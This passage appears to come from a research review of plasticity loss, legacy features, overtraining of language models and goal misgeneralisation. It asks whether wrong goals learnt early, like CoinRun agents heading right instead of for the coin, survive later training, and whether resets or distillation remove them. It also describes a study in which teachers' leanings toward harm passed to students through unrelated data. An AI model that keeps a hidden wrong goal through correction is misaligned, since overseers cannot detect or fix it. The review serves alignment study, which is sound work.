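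| REFIT | The policy's weights | The policy's behaviour and the value networks | Yes, the recorded data | An extra round of copying | 16 simulated tasks |

These tests don't support a single ranking. Plasticity injection and continual backpropagation both outperformed the alternatives tested in the papers that introduced them, but both did poorly in some of Han and colleagues' comparisons. Those comparisons used different tasks, and the image tests had at most 20 stages, whereas Dohare and colleagues ran thousands of tasks. A method that prevents slow damage over thousands of tasks may help little over 20.

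### Does the old concept disappear?

Suppose the maze agent that learnt to fetch red diamonds and then red crosses has a unit that responds only to diamonds. In mazes that contain only crosses, this unit is inactive and gets no gradient. Continual backpropagation, ReDo and calibrated partial resets would all treat it as nearly useless and reset it, fully or in part. The unit that detects red still helps the agent get reward, so all three would tend to protect it. If the designers want the agent to recognise crosses by their shape, these methods are therefore most likely to keep the concept of red, which the designers most need to remove.

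ReDo mostly resets units the agent isn't using. The tests in which Sokar and colleagues removed dormant units or reset active ones are consistent with this.

L2 Init should work in a similar way. Weights that serve only the preference for diamonds would drift back to their starting values, while those that detect red would stay. This could weaken the preference without a distinguishing environment, but only if the preference shared few weights with other functions. The agent could also lose useful skills that it didn't need in the new mazes.

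Plasticity injection keeps the old head permanently. To stop valuing diamonds, the agent would have to learn a correction that cancels the old head's output, and it has no reason to learn one in mazes without diamonds. AltNet erases each network, but the next one learns from a shared buffer that may still contain the old rewards. REFIT is designed to copy the old behaviour into a new network, but that network could base the behaviour on different features. If the recorded mazes contain only red diamonds, the new network could rely on colour, shape or both.

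Shrink-and-perturb weakens colour and shape in the same proportion, so colour keeps its advantage, and the noise could mask a faint shape feature. FIRE is more promising here because it strengthens the faint feature relative to the strong one, which would make gradient descent more likely to use shape on a task that either feature could solve. But FIRE doesn't remove the colour feature, and Han and colleagues designed it to stay as close to the old weights as possible. They also prove a limit on how much the network's representation can change for a given change in the weights.

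The experiments behind these remedies mostly measure accuracy, reward, active units, rank and weight size. The random-label tasks show that networks can replace old answers with new ones for the same images, but not that they can replace old concepts with new ones. Ash and Adams's comparison of weights before and after retraining comes closer to showing this, since the networks that generalised best had moved furthest from their old weights, but it doesn't identify which features they lost. A more direct test, which none of these experiments includes, would apply each remedy to the red-diamond agent, train it on red crosses, and then let it choose between a red diamond and a blue cross.

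## Can a network learn new data and still keep its old concepts?

A network that fits new data with old features can look normal in training, with the problem appearing only on inputs it hasn't trained on. Later experiments show that training can often overwrite the old features if the weights move far enough, but this doesn't guarantee that the network learns the concept its designers wanted.

### Normal training accuracy, worse test accuracy

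Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 passes over the data. They altered the training data during the first 1,000 passes and used the full, clean dataset for the last 1,500. In one version, the network started with a small part of the dataset and got more images after every pass. In another, every image started with a wrong label, and they corrected a fixed number of labels after each pass. In a variant of this second version, they also redrew the remaining wrong labels before every pass. These changes loosely imitate the shifting data and targets of reinforcement learning.

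| Data in the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Growing dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All the networks fitted the clean training images almost perfectly, but those given altered data early in training made more mistakes on test images. The growing dataset was the most harmful, although all its labels were correct. Test accuracy had levelled off by the end of training, so more training with the same settings probably wouldn't have helped.

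The data changed gradually in all three versions. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, gradual change had preserved a network's ability to fit new labels. These networks also kept that ability, but they still generalised worse.

### Legacy features

To explain the result, Igl and colleagues proposed that a network tends to reuse features it already has instead of learning new ones. A legacy feature is one learnt on earlier data that the network reuses on new data even though it could learn a better one. If so, early features should do the most harm when they are useful but mediocre. The network would be unlikely to reuse useless features, and reusing excellent ones would do no harm.

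They tested this by training each network for 700 passes on data with a fixed share left unaltered, then for 800 passes on clean data. Across many networks, they varied that share from almost none to all. To measure how useful the early features were, they froze those features after the first stage, trained a new last layer on the clean data and checked its test accuracy. They did the same after the second stage to measure the final features.

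Early features that supported about 30% accuracy did little harm to the final result, but those that supported about 60% caused a marked drop. The researchers trained a new last layer in each case, so the drop came from the features and not from old output weights.

This result also counts against dead units as the main cause. The networks first trained on the most heavily altered data, with nearly all the labels wrong or nearly all the images missing, had the least useful early features but recovered well. They should have recovered worst if the first stage had mainly caused dead units or made the networks inflexible in some other way. Dead units may still matter for the Atari agents and long task sequences in earlier sections, where networks had trouble fitting the new data at all.

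The hypothesis also predicts that a network with mediocre legacy features will need more of them, because each one works for fewer images. The singular values of the final representations fit this prediction. Networks whose early features were moderately useful spread their representations over more directions than networks whose early features were useless. A developer who watched only for representation collapse would have missed the problem, because the worse networks had representations that looked richer.

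The evidence is still indirect. Igl and colleagues didn't track any particular feature from one stage to the next, and they varied how useful the features were only by changing how much of the early data was correct.

### Relearning in a fresh network

The damaged networks still gave the right answers on their training images, so Igl and colleagues used distillation, training a fresh network (the student) to copy the answers of a damaged one (the teacher). The student never saw the true labels, but after 1,000 passes it matched the test accuracy of a network trained on clean data throughout. This was a favourable case because the teacher labelled more than 99% of its training images correctly, so copying its answers was almost the same as retraining on the true labels.

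Their method for agents, iterated relearning or ITER, repeats this during reinforcement learning:

1. Train the agent with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO.
2. Create a student network with random weights.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's action probabilities and value estimates in the states the teacher visits.
4. Replace the teacher with the student, and continue from step 1.

The student trains alongside the teacher on the same batches of experience, so ITER needs no extra data from the environment. The student also learns from the rewards in those batches, and the weight on copying the teacher falls to zero by the end of each round. Students that only copied the teacher did worse than those that also learned from rewards.

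In Multiroom, an agent crosses up to four connected rooms to reach a goal, and the layout changes every episode. ITER outperformed plain PPO over 12 runs, mostly in layouts with more rooms. It was also tested on ProcGen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, where agents trained on 500 levels per game and then played new ones. ITER raised the average test score across six games. In BigFish, it raised scores on both training and new levels. In Climber, it raised them only on new levels, which fits the idea that the student had learnt better features. The agents already had a penalty on large weights, so ordinary regularisation hadn't solved the problem. But the researchers chose games where agents had room to generalise better, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

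Legacy features may be only part of the reason ITER works. According to *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it is still not entirely clear why distilling a policy into a fresh network helps it generalise. One theoretical result suggests that training on an agent's own value estimates makes its value function less smooth. A student that copies a finished policy avoids much of that training, so it could generalise better even if the teacher had no legacy features.

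### Distilling an agent with the wrong goal

Distillation copies behaviour, so its effect on a wrong goal depends on whether that goal shows in the data. Suppose the teacher is the maze agent that learnt to fetch red diamonds and then red crosses, and the student sees only mazes with red crosses. In those mazes, heading for red and heading for crosses produce the same moves. The student has no strong red feature from earlier training, so it should favour crosses, like the fresh agent that Brown and Young trained on them. The teacher's preference for diamonds would not appear in the data, so the student might never acquire it.

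If the data also include a maze where the teacher walks past a blue cross to reach a red diamond, the student will learn to do the same. ITER's rewards would discourage this only if the designers had already chosen not to reward it.

Work on removing skills from language models supports the first half of this. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then suppressed its Korean. A little more training on Korean restored it. When they distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialised network, that network relearnt Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any.

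They also trained the original model to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean. The match was nearly perfect, yet the original model still relearnt Korean quickly, while a fresh network trained to match the same outputs did not. Models that behave alike can therefore be very different internally, and old weights can retain a skill that no longer shows in behaviour. But the researchers knew which skill they wanted to remove, and their teacher model suppressed it on Korean text during distillation, which designers couldn't arrange for a wrong goal they hadn't noticed.

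A student can also pick up a bad feature that its teacher never used. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) describes image classifiers distilled on data with an artificial misleading cue. With simple methods, the students' accuracy on test images fell almost to chance. A method that kept the student closer to how the teacher reached its answers did much better. If the teacher had the wrong concepts, however, such a method would help preserve them.

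Designers also cannot be sure that unrelated data are safe. *Imprinting* (2026) describes students trained on correct answers to science and mathematics questions, produced by teachers that differed in whether they tended to accept or avoid harm. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals, but the paper concludes that distillation can shift a student's behaviour. A goal might therefore leave traces in answers that have no obvious connection with it.

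### How one feature starves another

A network may reuse an old feature because that feature leaves little gradient for learning a better one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

Suppose a classifier must separate class A, which contains only red crosses in training, from class B, which contains only blue diamonds. Let y be +1 for A and −1 for B. The colour feature c and the shape feature s both equal y for every training object. The classifier computes

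score = w_c × c + w_s × s,

and its margin m is y times the score, which here is w_c + w_s. The usual logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the size of its gradient for either weight is

1 / (1 + e^m).

With both weights at zero, the margin is 0 and the gradient is 0.5. If earlier training has raised the colour weight to 4, the margin is 4 and the gradient is 0.018, so the shape weight initially grows about 28 times more slowly. The margin keeps growing as the shape weight rises, so with very small steps the shape weight takes about 42 times as long to reach 1 as it does when both weights start at zero.

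Training for longer doesn't fix the imbalance either, because both weights get the same updates. The colour weight stays 4 ahead, and the network continues to put blue crosses in class B. But if a blue cross labelled A enters the training data, its margin is −4 and its gradient is 0.98, about 55 times that of a red cross. This gradient raises the shape weight and lowers the colour weight. The network could therefore change quickly, but only once the data contain an object whose colour and shape indicate different classes.

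*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength. The proof treats the features as fixed, so it covers how a network weights its features, not whether it builds new ones.

The paper's experiments use ordinary networks. In one, a network sorts handwritten digits into low and high. Colour matches the label for 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A standard network scored 23.7% on the test, far worse than guessing, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0%. Adding a penalty on large output scores raised the standard network's result to 68.4%, although the researchers used test images to tune the penalty.

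The penalised network still learnt colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, it scored 9.4%, the same as the standard network. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. The researchers applied the penalty from the start of training. In the worked example, adding it after the network had learnt colour would change both weights equally and leave colour just as far ahead.

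A network can sometimes learn the better feature despite starvation. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks that seem to rely heavily on misleading cues, such as image backgrounds, often learn the intended features well enough too. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images where the cue no longer predicts the answer, matched or beat the best existing methods. In those cases the network already has the right concept, and retraining only has to change the weights on it.

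The old concept can also remain. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that a misleading cue that had strongly predicted the labels stayed readable in the network even after long training, while a weaker cue faded as the network learnt the intended feature. Retraining the last layer worked by reducing the network's reliance on the cue that remained. This was not enough for the networks that Igl and colleagues studied. Even with a new last layer trained on the clean data, they performed worse than networks with better early features.

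### Warm starts and critical periods

Warm-starting means continuing from trained weights when new data arrive, instead of starting again from random ones. This can lower accuracy, and the loss is called the warm-starting penalty. In experiments by Ash and Adams, the penalty was 3.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on CIFAR-100, which has more classes and fewer images of each. Smaller first datasets caused larger penalties. Logistic regression, which has no hidden features to reuse, lost less than one point on every dataset.

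Besides shrink-and-perturb, Ash and Adams tried three kinds of regularisation. These helped, but networks trained from scratch with the same regularisation still did better. Engineers face the same problem. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026) compares two ways of continuing training on a growing dataset, and the better one depends on the task.

Flawed early data can do more lasting harm than missing data. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. They trained networks on the blurred images, then gave each network 160 passes over sharp ones. If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 passes, the network ended with up to three times the normal error. A 40-pass blur did the most damage when it began around pass 30, and almost none when it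 began much later. They compare this to kittens deprived of sight in one eye, whose vision recovers poorly if the deprivation continues past a critical period.

The type of flaw also mattered. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels did no lasting harm, because an upside-down cat still has fur and edges, and permuted labels require changes mainly in the last layer. Replacing every image with random noise did harm, but less than blurring. This resembles the result for legacy features. A network trained on blurred images learns coarse features that remain partly useful on sharp images, while one trained on noise learns little it can reuse.

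Achille and colleagues also measured how much small changes to each layer's weights affected the output. Networks trained on sharp images depended most on their middle layers, whereas those trained on blurred images depended most on the top layer. The middle layers became more important again if the blur ended early, but the balance barely changed if it ended late. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks whose units only compute weighted sums. Those units can't die as ReLUs can, so dead units aren't necessary for a critical period.

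### Overwriting the old features

Later work suggests that many of these "permanent" effects come from small training steps. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated both kinds of experiment with an 18-layer network whose learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per pass. After 140 passes on flawed data, the network began its clean training with steps about 70 times smaller than those of a fresh network. Raising the rate back to 0.1 for the clean training eliminated the warm-starting penalty and nearly all the damage from blurring.

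Step size may not explain everything, since Achille and colleagues also found critical periods with a constant learning rate. When Pawlak corrupted only some classes, the network later confused them with others, and raising the learning rate was less effective at correcting this. Overall accuracy could remain high, so a developer might not notice the problem. A wrong concept that affects only a few situations could be similarly hard to find.

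*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* tests more directly whether larger steps change the representation. Grokking is when a network memorises its training examples and then, often much later, starts to answer new ones correctly. The researchers trained a small network to add numbers modulo 117, using a fifth of all possible pairs, which it memorised almost immediately. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 made the network generalise even after several hundred thousand steps without doing so, but 0.001 was too low. The network already answered every training example correctly before the change, so features can change without training errors.

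They then trained image classifiers for 70 passes on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10, and for another 70 on the full dataset. When they kept the length of the weights constant and raised the learning rate for the second stage, all the classifiers reached the same test accuracy. When they let the weights grow, updates of a similar size changed the representation less, and the classifiers that had started on part of the data still ended with lower test accuracy.

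In one version, a monitor raised the learning rate when it detected a sudden change in the loss. This monitor would probably miss the hardest cases of legacy features. Some of the maze agents kept earning full reward when the goal object changed, so there might be no sudden change in the loss to detect.

Reinforcement learning also tolerates large learning rates less well. With few updates per step of experience (a low replay ratio), repeatedly raising the learning rate helped in some Atari games, but a single gradual decrease usually did about as well. At a higher replay ratio, DQN improved in several games but became unstable in others, including Seaquest. The most reliable schedule raised the rate repeatedly during the first 40 million frames and then kept it low. This schedule helps an agent replace features it formed early in training, but designers who discover a wrong goal later would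 have to raise the rate again and accept the instability.

Larger steps also don't determine which concept a network will prefer. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, better features probably help with the extra images. But in mazes with only red crosses, redness predicts the reward as well as shape does, so an agent could rebuild its features and still pursue red.

### Early directions of change

Early learning can also influence how a representation changes later. In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of pretrained image classifier on short sequences of tasks. They recorded how the features of a fixed set of images moved during the second task and extracted the 8 to 24 main directions of that movement. On later tasks, the features moved more along these directions than along comparable random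 ones.

To check that this came from the network's history, they copied a network after its first task, trained the copies on different second tasks, and then trained them all on the same data. On average, each copy's features favoured the directions from its own second task. In another experiment, they penalised movement along the early directions during the last task. Average accuracy on that task over five passes was 6 to 22 percentage points lower than when they penalised a similar amount of movement along random directions.

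These directions are not old concepts, and Deng and colleagues stress that a representation can change substantially while moving along them. The directions may even make learning easier. But two networks that see the same corrective data could revise their features differently because of what they learnt earlier. The study covers only pretrained classifiers on a few tasks, and its experiment with copies used only one choice of classes for each dataset. It doesn't show whether larger training steps would remove the effect.

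## Do large language models lose the ability to learn too?

Small language models do lose some of their ability to learn if they train for long enough. The loss is slight and starts later in larger models. For models with billions of parameters, the evidence is harder to interpret. Long training in one stage can worsen the results of the next, and reinforcement learning can stall, but both can happen in a network that can still learn.

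A language model does most of its learning in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller and more specific dataset, and often follow that with reinforcement learning.

### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained GPT-style models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before returning to English with new text. One cycle took 40 billion tokens, and the longest runs lasted 48 cycles, or about 1.9 trillion tokens.

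After each cycle, the researchers tested a copy of the model by training it on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight languages. They scored the copy by the area under its loss curve, where a smaller area is better, so a copy whose loss fell early did well. They also cleared the optimiser's running averages at the start of each language, so stale averages can't explain the results.

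Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, though most improved first. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh. The changes were small. At its best, the 53-million-parameter model scored 0.5% better than after its first cycle, and the largest model scored a little over 1.5% better. The language that came just before the test affected scores by about as much, up to 2% in the three smallest models.

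The decline is also relative to each model's own peak. The 27-million-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens before it learned Vietnamese worse than it had after one cycle. A larger model can be past its peak and still learn Vietnamese better than it did early on, because its training on other languages helps.

The decline can happen without abrupt switches between languages. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, which is closer to ordinary pretraining. All three still declined, though the 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion to fall below its first score. They didn't repeat this test with the five larger models.

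### Symptoms that don't match

None of the usual symptoms tracked the loss of learning ability. The average weight grew in the 53-million-parameter model during the first seven cycles, while the model was getting better at learning Vietnamese, and shrank in the 106-million-parameter model between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while that model was getting worse.

Dormant units accumulated in both models, mostly in a single layer. More than 95% of the units in the eighth layer of the 53-million-parameter model went dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity than either, and its share of dormant units didn't rise after the fifth cycle, even though its learning kept getting worse.

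The third symptom concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. Each attention head spreads a fixed total weight over those tokens, and its entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted a head as "lazy" if its entropy was above 90% of the maximum, which means it roughly averages all the tokens, and as "collapsed" if its entropy was below 10%, which means it puts most of its weight on very few. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one. In the 106-million-parameter model, lazy heads became more common before the decline, but in the 12-million-parameter model they did so only after it.

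These symptoms could still do harm in combination, as they did in the smaller networks described earlier. But a developer couldn't use any one of them to tell whether a language model was losing plasticity.

### A law for when the loss begins

To estimate when the loss began, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested the models more often around their peaks, smoothed the scores and took the best point. They then fitted the formula

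T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tasks, of 5 billion tokens each, before the loss begins.

| Parameters | Tasks before the loss began | Tasks according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
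| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

For a model with a billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, which gives about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For seven billion parameters, the result is about 9 trillion tokens. Doubling a model's size multiplies the number of tokens by only about 1.8, which is why Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays the loss with diminishing returns. That conclusion depends on the exponent being below 1, but the exponent's standard error is 0.10, so 1 is less than two standard errors away.

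For a trillion parameters, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens. This estimate is very unreliable because such a model is about 3,000 times larger than the largest one measured. Changing the exponent by one standard error, while keeping the curve through the middle of the data, changes the estimate to about 190 trillion or 1,500 trillion. The type of curve matters even more. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also fitted a logarithmic curve, which would put the onset at only 1.6 trillion tokens. When predicting a model left out of the fit, that curve was off by about 25 tasks, compared with 18 for the formula above.

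### Models that are harder to fine-tune

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from larger models in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, versions with more pretraining were always better. After fine-tuning, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the version with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall it was no better than a version with 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

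The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, while OLMo models with seven billion parameters showed no decline up to 3 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that both results fit their formula. This is some support, but it is weak, since many formulas would fit one model that declined and one that didn't. The formula also predicts that the decline begins at about 10 trillion tokens for a model with eight billion parameters, and Springer and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion. If the formula holds for ordinary pretraining, some widely used models have already been trained past the point where the decline begins.

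The OLMo versions came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as token count. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models trained on more tokens, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity.

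A more sensitive model can be fine-tuned with smaller steps, but it may then learn too little. Springer and colleagues gave each 30-million-parameter model the learning rate that worked best for the new task. On four of the six highlighted tasks, the most heavily pretrained models still ended up worse at predicting web text. On two of the six, they were also worse at the new task.

They explain the sensitivity with a two-layer network that only computes weighted sums and learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. But if noise of variance γ² then hits every weight, the new feature adds about 2dγ²σ of damage, where d is the number of inputs. The net change is

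(2dγ² − σ) × σ.

With 100 inputs and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss after noise by 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. The model learns the weakest features last in pretraining, so beyond some point each new feature adds more loss by making the model sensitive to noise than it removes.

### Is a fragile model a rigid one?

Catastrophic overtraining differs from plasticity loss, though Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat it as one form of it. Their Vietnamese test measures only how well a model learns something new, while most of the damage Springer and colleagues measured was forgetting of what the model already knew. In their simplified network, fine-tuning can't create a feature that pretraining never learned, so longer pretraining gives fine-tuning more features to change.

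Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, describe overtrained models as more plastic and less stable. They attribute this to sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. Gradient descent with learning rate η tends to increase sharpness until it reaches about 2/η. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which raises this limit, so the model can settle in a much sharper region of the loss.

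The clearest example is SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the model from before and after the learning rate began to fall. Fine-tuning moved the model's representation by about the same amount in the earlier versions, but both the movement and the forgetting rose sharply in the later ones. This points to the falling learning rate as a cause, not simply the number of tokens.

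It probably isn't the whole explanation. The small models that Springer and colleagues trained all finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more sensitive. However, those models had also spent more steps at low learning rates. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the link is correlational. They also compared models by their fit to the fine-tuning data, not their performance on new examples of the task.

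*The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small disturbances change the outcome of training, reports another sign of fragility. Longer pretraining made small image models more stable under later training, but it could make language models, including OLMo, less stable.

For an agent's ontology, this is almost the opposite of hardening. Each training step changes an overtrained model's representation more, so its old features are easier to overwrite, but it is difficult to overwrite only the ones that need correcting. Developers who want to protect the model's other abilities have to use small steps, and Rofin and colleagues found that small steps preserve the old features, which can make the model hard to correct.

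### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Too much fine-tuning can also spoil the reinforcement learning that follows. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions to maths problems, for either 2 or 32 passes over the data, and then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning.

| Preparation | Average score before reinforcement learning | Average score after |
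|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then partly undone | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The version with 32 passes started slightly ahead but gained only 4.9 points, compared with 7.9 for the other. Its gradients were larger, yet its weights changed less, as did those of the Atari agents that Abbas and colleagues rotated through several games. It had also become extremely confident about each next token, so it rarely produced alternatives to learn from. This lack of exploration could explain at least part of its smaller gain.

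The last row shows their remedy. They averaged the overtrained weights with the weights from before fine-tuning, then returned the units most responsible for the overconfidence to their earlier values. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0. This method restores the ability to learn by undoing recent training. Because it resets the model to its pretrained state and not to random weights, it would bring back a concept formed in pretraining rather than remove it.

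Training for thirty-two passes without lowering the learning rate is an extreme test. Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model they trained to handle customer requests. After reinforcement learning, the overtrained version averaged 52.5 and the moderately trained version averaged 53.8, though the overtrained version did better on one of the two customer-service tests.

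### When reinforcement learning stalls

Long reinforcement-learning runs often stop making progress, but in several cases researchers restarted progress without repairing the network. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a team at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, code, science and logic problems whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training made the better-than-average ones more likely. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself.

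Towards the end of the first stage, the model's scores became unstable and fell. The team replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model, reset the optimiser's state and continued with the same settings, and the scores began to improve again. Neither step changes the model's weights, so the model must still have been able to learn. The penalty for differing from the reference copy had probably grown until it kept the model from improving.

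Later, a model from the same project stalled again after 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that more training with 16 answers per problem eventually lowered its maths scores, while training with 512 answers raised them. Training needs at least one correct answer to reinforce. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 16 answers include a correct one only 1.6% of the time, but 512 answers do so 40% of the time.

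New problems can help too. *RLVE* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on about 136,000 problems. Training on new kinds of problems for 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average score by 3.37 points, while 3,600 more GPU-hours on the old problems raised it by only 0.49. Not every run stalls. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the reward of a 7-billion-parameter model rose steadily throughout training.

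Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026) that training can stall even if nothing is wrong with the network. They measure coverage, the average number of attempts a model needs to produce a best answer. In their proof, the gradients are exact, and the model has no features that could harden because every answer has its own adjustable score.

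Suppose a model gives the best answer (reward 1) 20% of the time, a good answer (reward 0.9) 60% of the time, and one of thousands of wrong answers (reward 0), each of them rare, the other 20%. The average reward is 0.74. Each answer's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage over that average, which is 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best answer and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the good one. Because the good answer's score rises more, the best answer becomes slightly less likely even as the average reward rises.

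In the worst case, the best answer becomes so rare that recovering it takes exponentially many steps. A penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point doesn't solve this, because it has to be weak enough to let the model improve. Huang and colleagues show that repeatedly updating the penalty's reference copy to the latest model solves the problem, at least when the features are fixed. This result supports what the NVIDIA team had already done in practice.

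Other failures look more like plasticity loss but may have the same cause. *Reasoning Portability* (2026) describes image-and-text models trained on a sequence of tasks by reinforcement learning. With a weak penalty or none, their ability to learn later tasks could fall to zero, because they had stopped exploring and their gradients had become too small. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can reduce the range of problems a model can solve, because practice on problems it already handles well interferes with its ability to solve others.

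Stalled exploration can make a model hard to correct even if its weights remain plastic. If the model now produces the intended behaviour too rarely for training to reward it, supplying examples may help more than resetting units.

### What remains unknown for the largest models

No one knows how much plasticity, if any, today's largest models have lost. The largest model in the Vietnamese test had 314 million parameters, and the experiments on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used models with at most 8 billion. It is also unknown whether the formula holds for commercial pretraining, which uses a falling learning rate and differs from the experiment in other ways.

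The effect of many rounds of post-training is equally unclear. Liu and colleagues studied a single switch from imitation learning to reinforcement learning, and the language-model test of FIRE had only two stages. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention an earlier study of models with more than a billion parameters, but it covered just eight tasks, which may be too few for any loss of learning ability to appear. A model that its developer keeps updating for years could go through far more stages.

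Developers could run the test on their own models by training copies of early and late versions on the same new material. Finding suitable material would be difficult, since a model pretrained on much of the web has already seen most written languages. They would also need to track forgetting separately, to avoid mistaking a model that forgets easily for one that can't learn.

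## Do goals learnt early survive later training, and what corrects them?

Goals learnt early often survive later training. An agent unlearns a wrong goal in situations where pursuing it lowers its reward, and training may contain few or no such situations. Resetting the agent's weights can remove what an earlier stage of training left behind, but it doesn't add these situations, and the fresh network learns its goal from whatever data and rewards the designers give it.

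### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left edge of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on many levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end of the level. The training reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, and going right seems to be easier to learn.

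This is the standard example of goal misgeneralisation. It is easy to miss if one only counts coins, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a script that only moved right and sometimes jumped. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and pits.

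Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on different mixtures of levels with fixed and randomly placed coins. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. Each agent trained on its mixture from the start, so they tested prevention and did not test how many levels with randomly placed coins would correct an agent that already heads right.

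Also, 2% is not always enough. In a maze game, the same researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always exactly in the corner.

The CoinRun agents had learnt two wrong goals, one in the policy and one in the value function. Their value estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no significant difference to those estimates. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though its value estimates were highest just before that point. Resetting only the policy or only the value function could therefore leave the other's wrong goal in place.

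### One goal, then another

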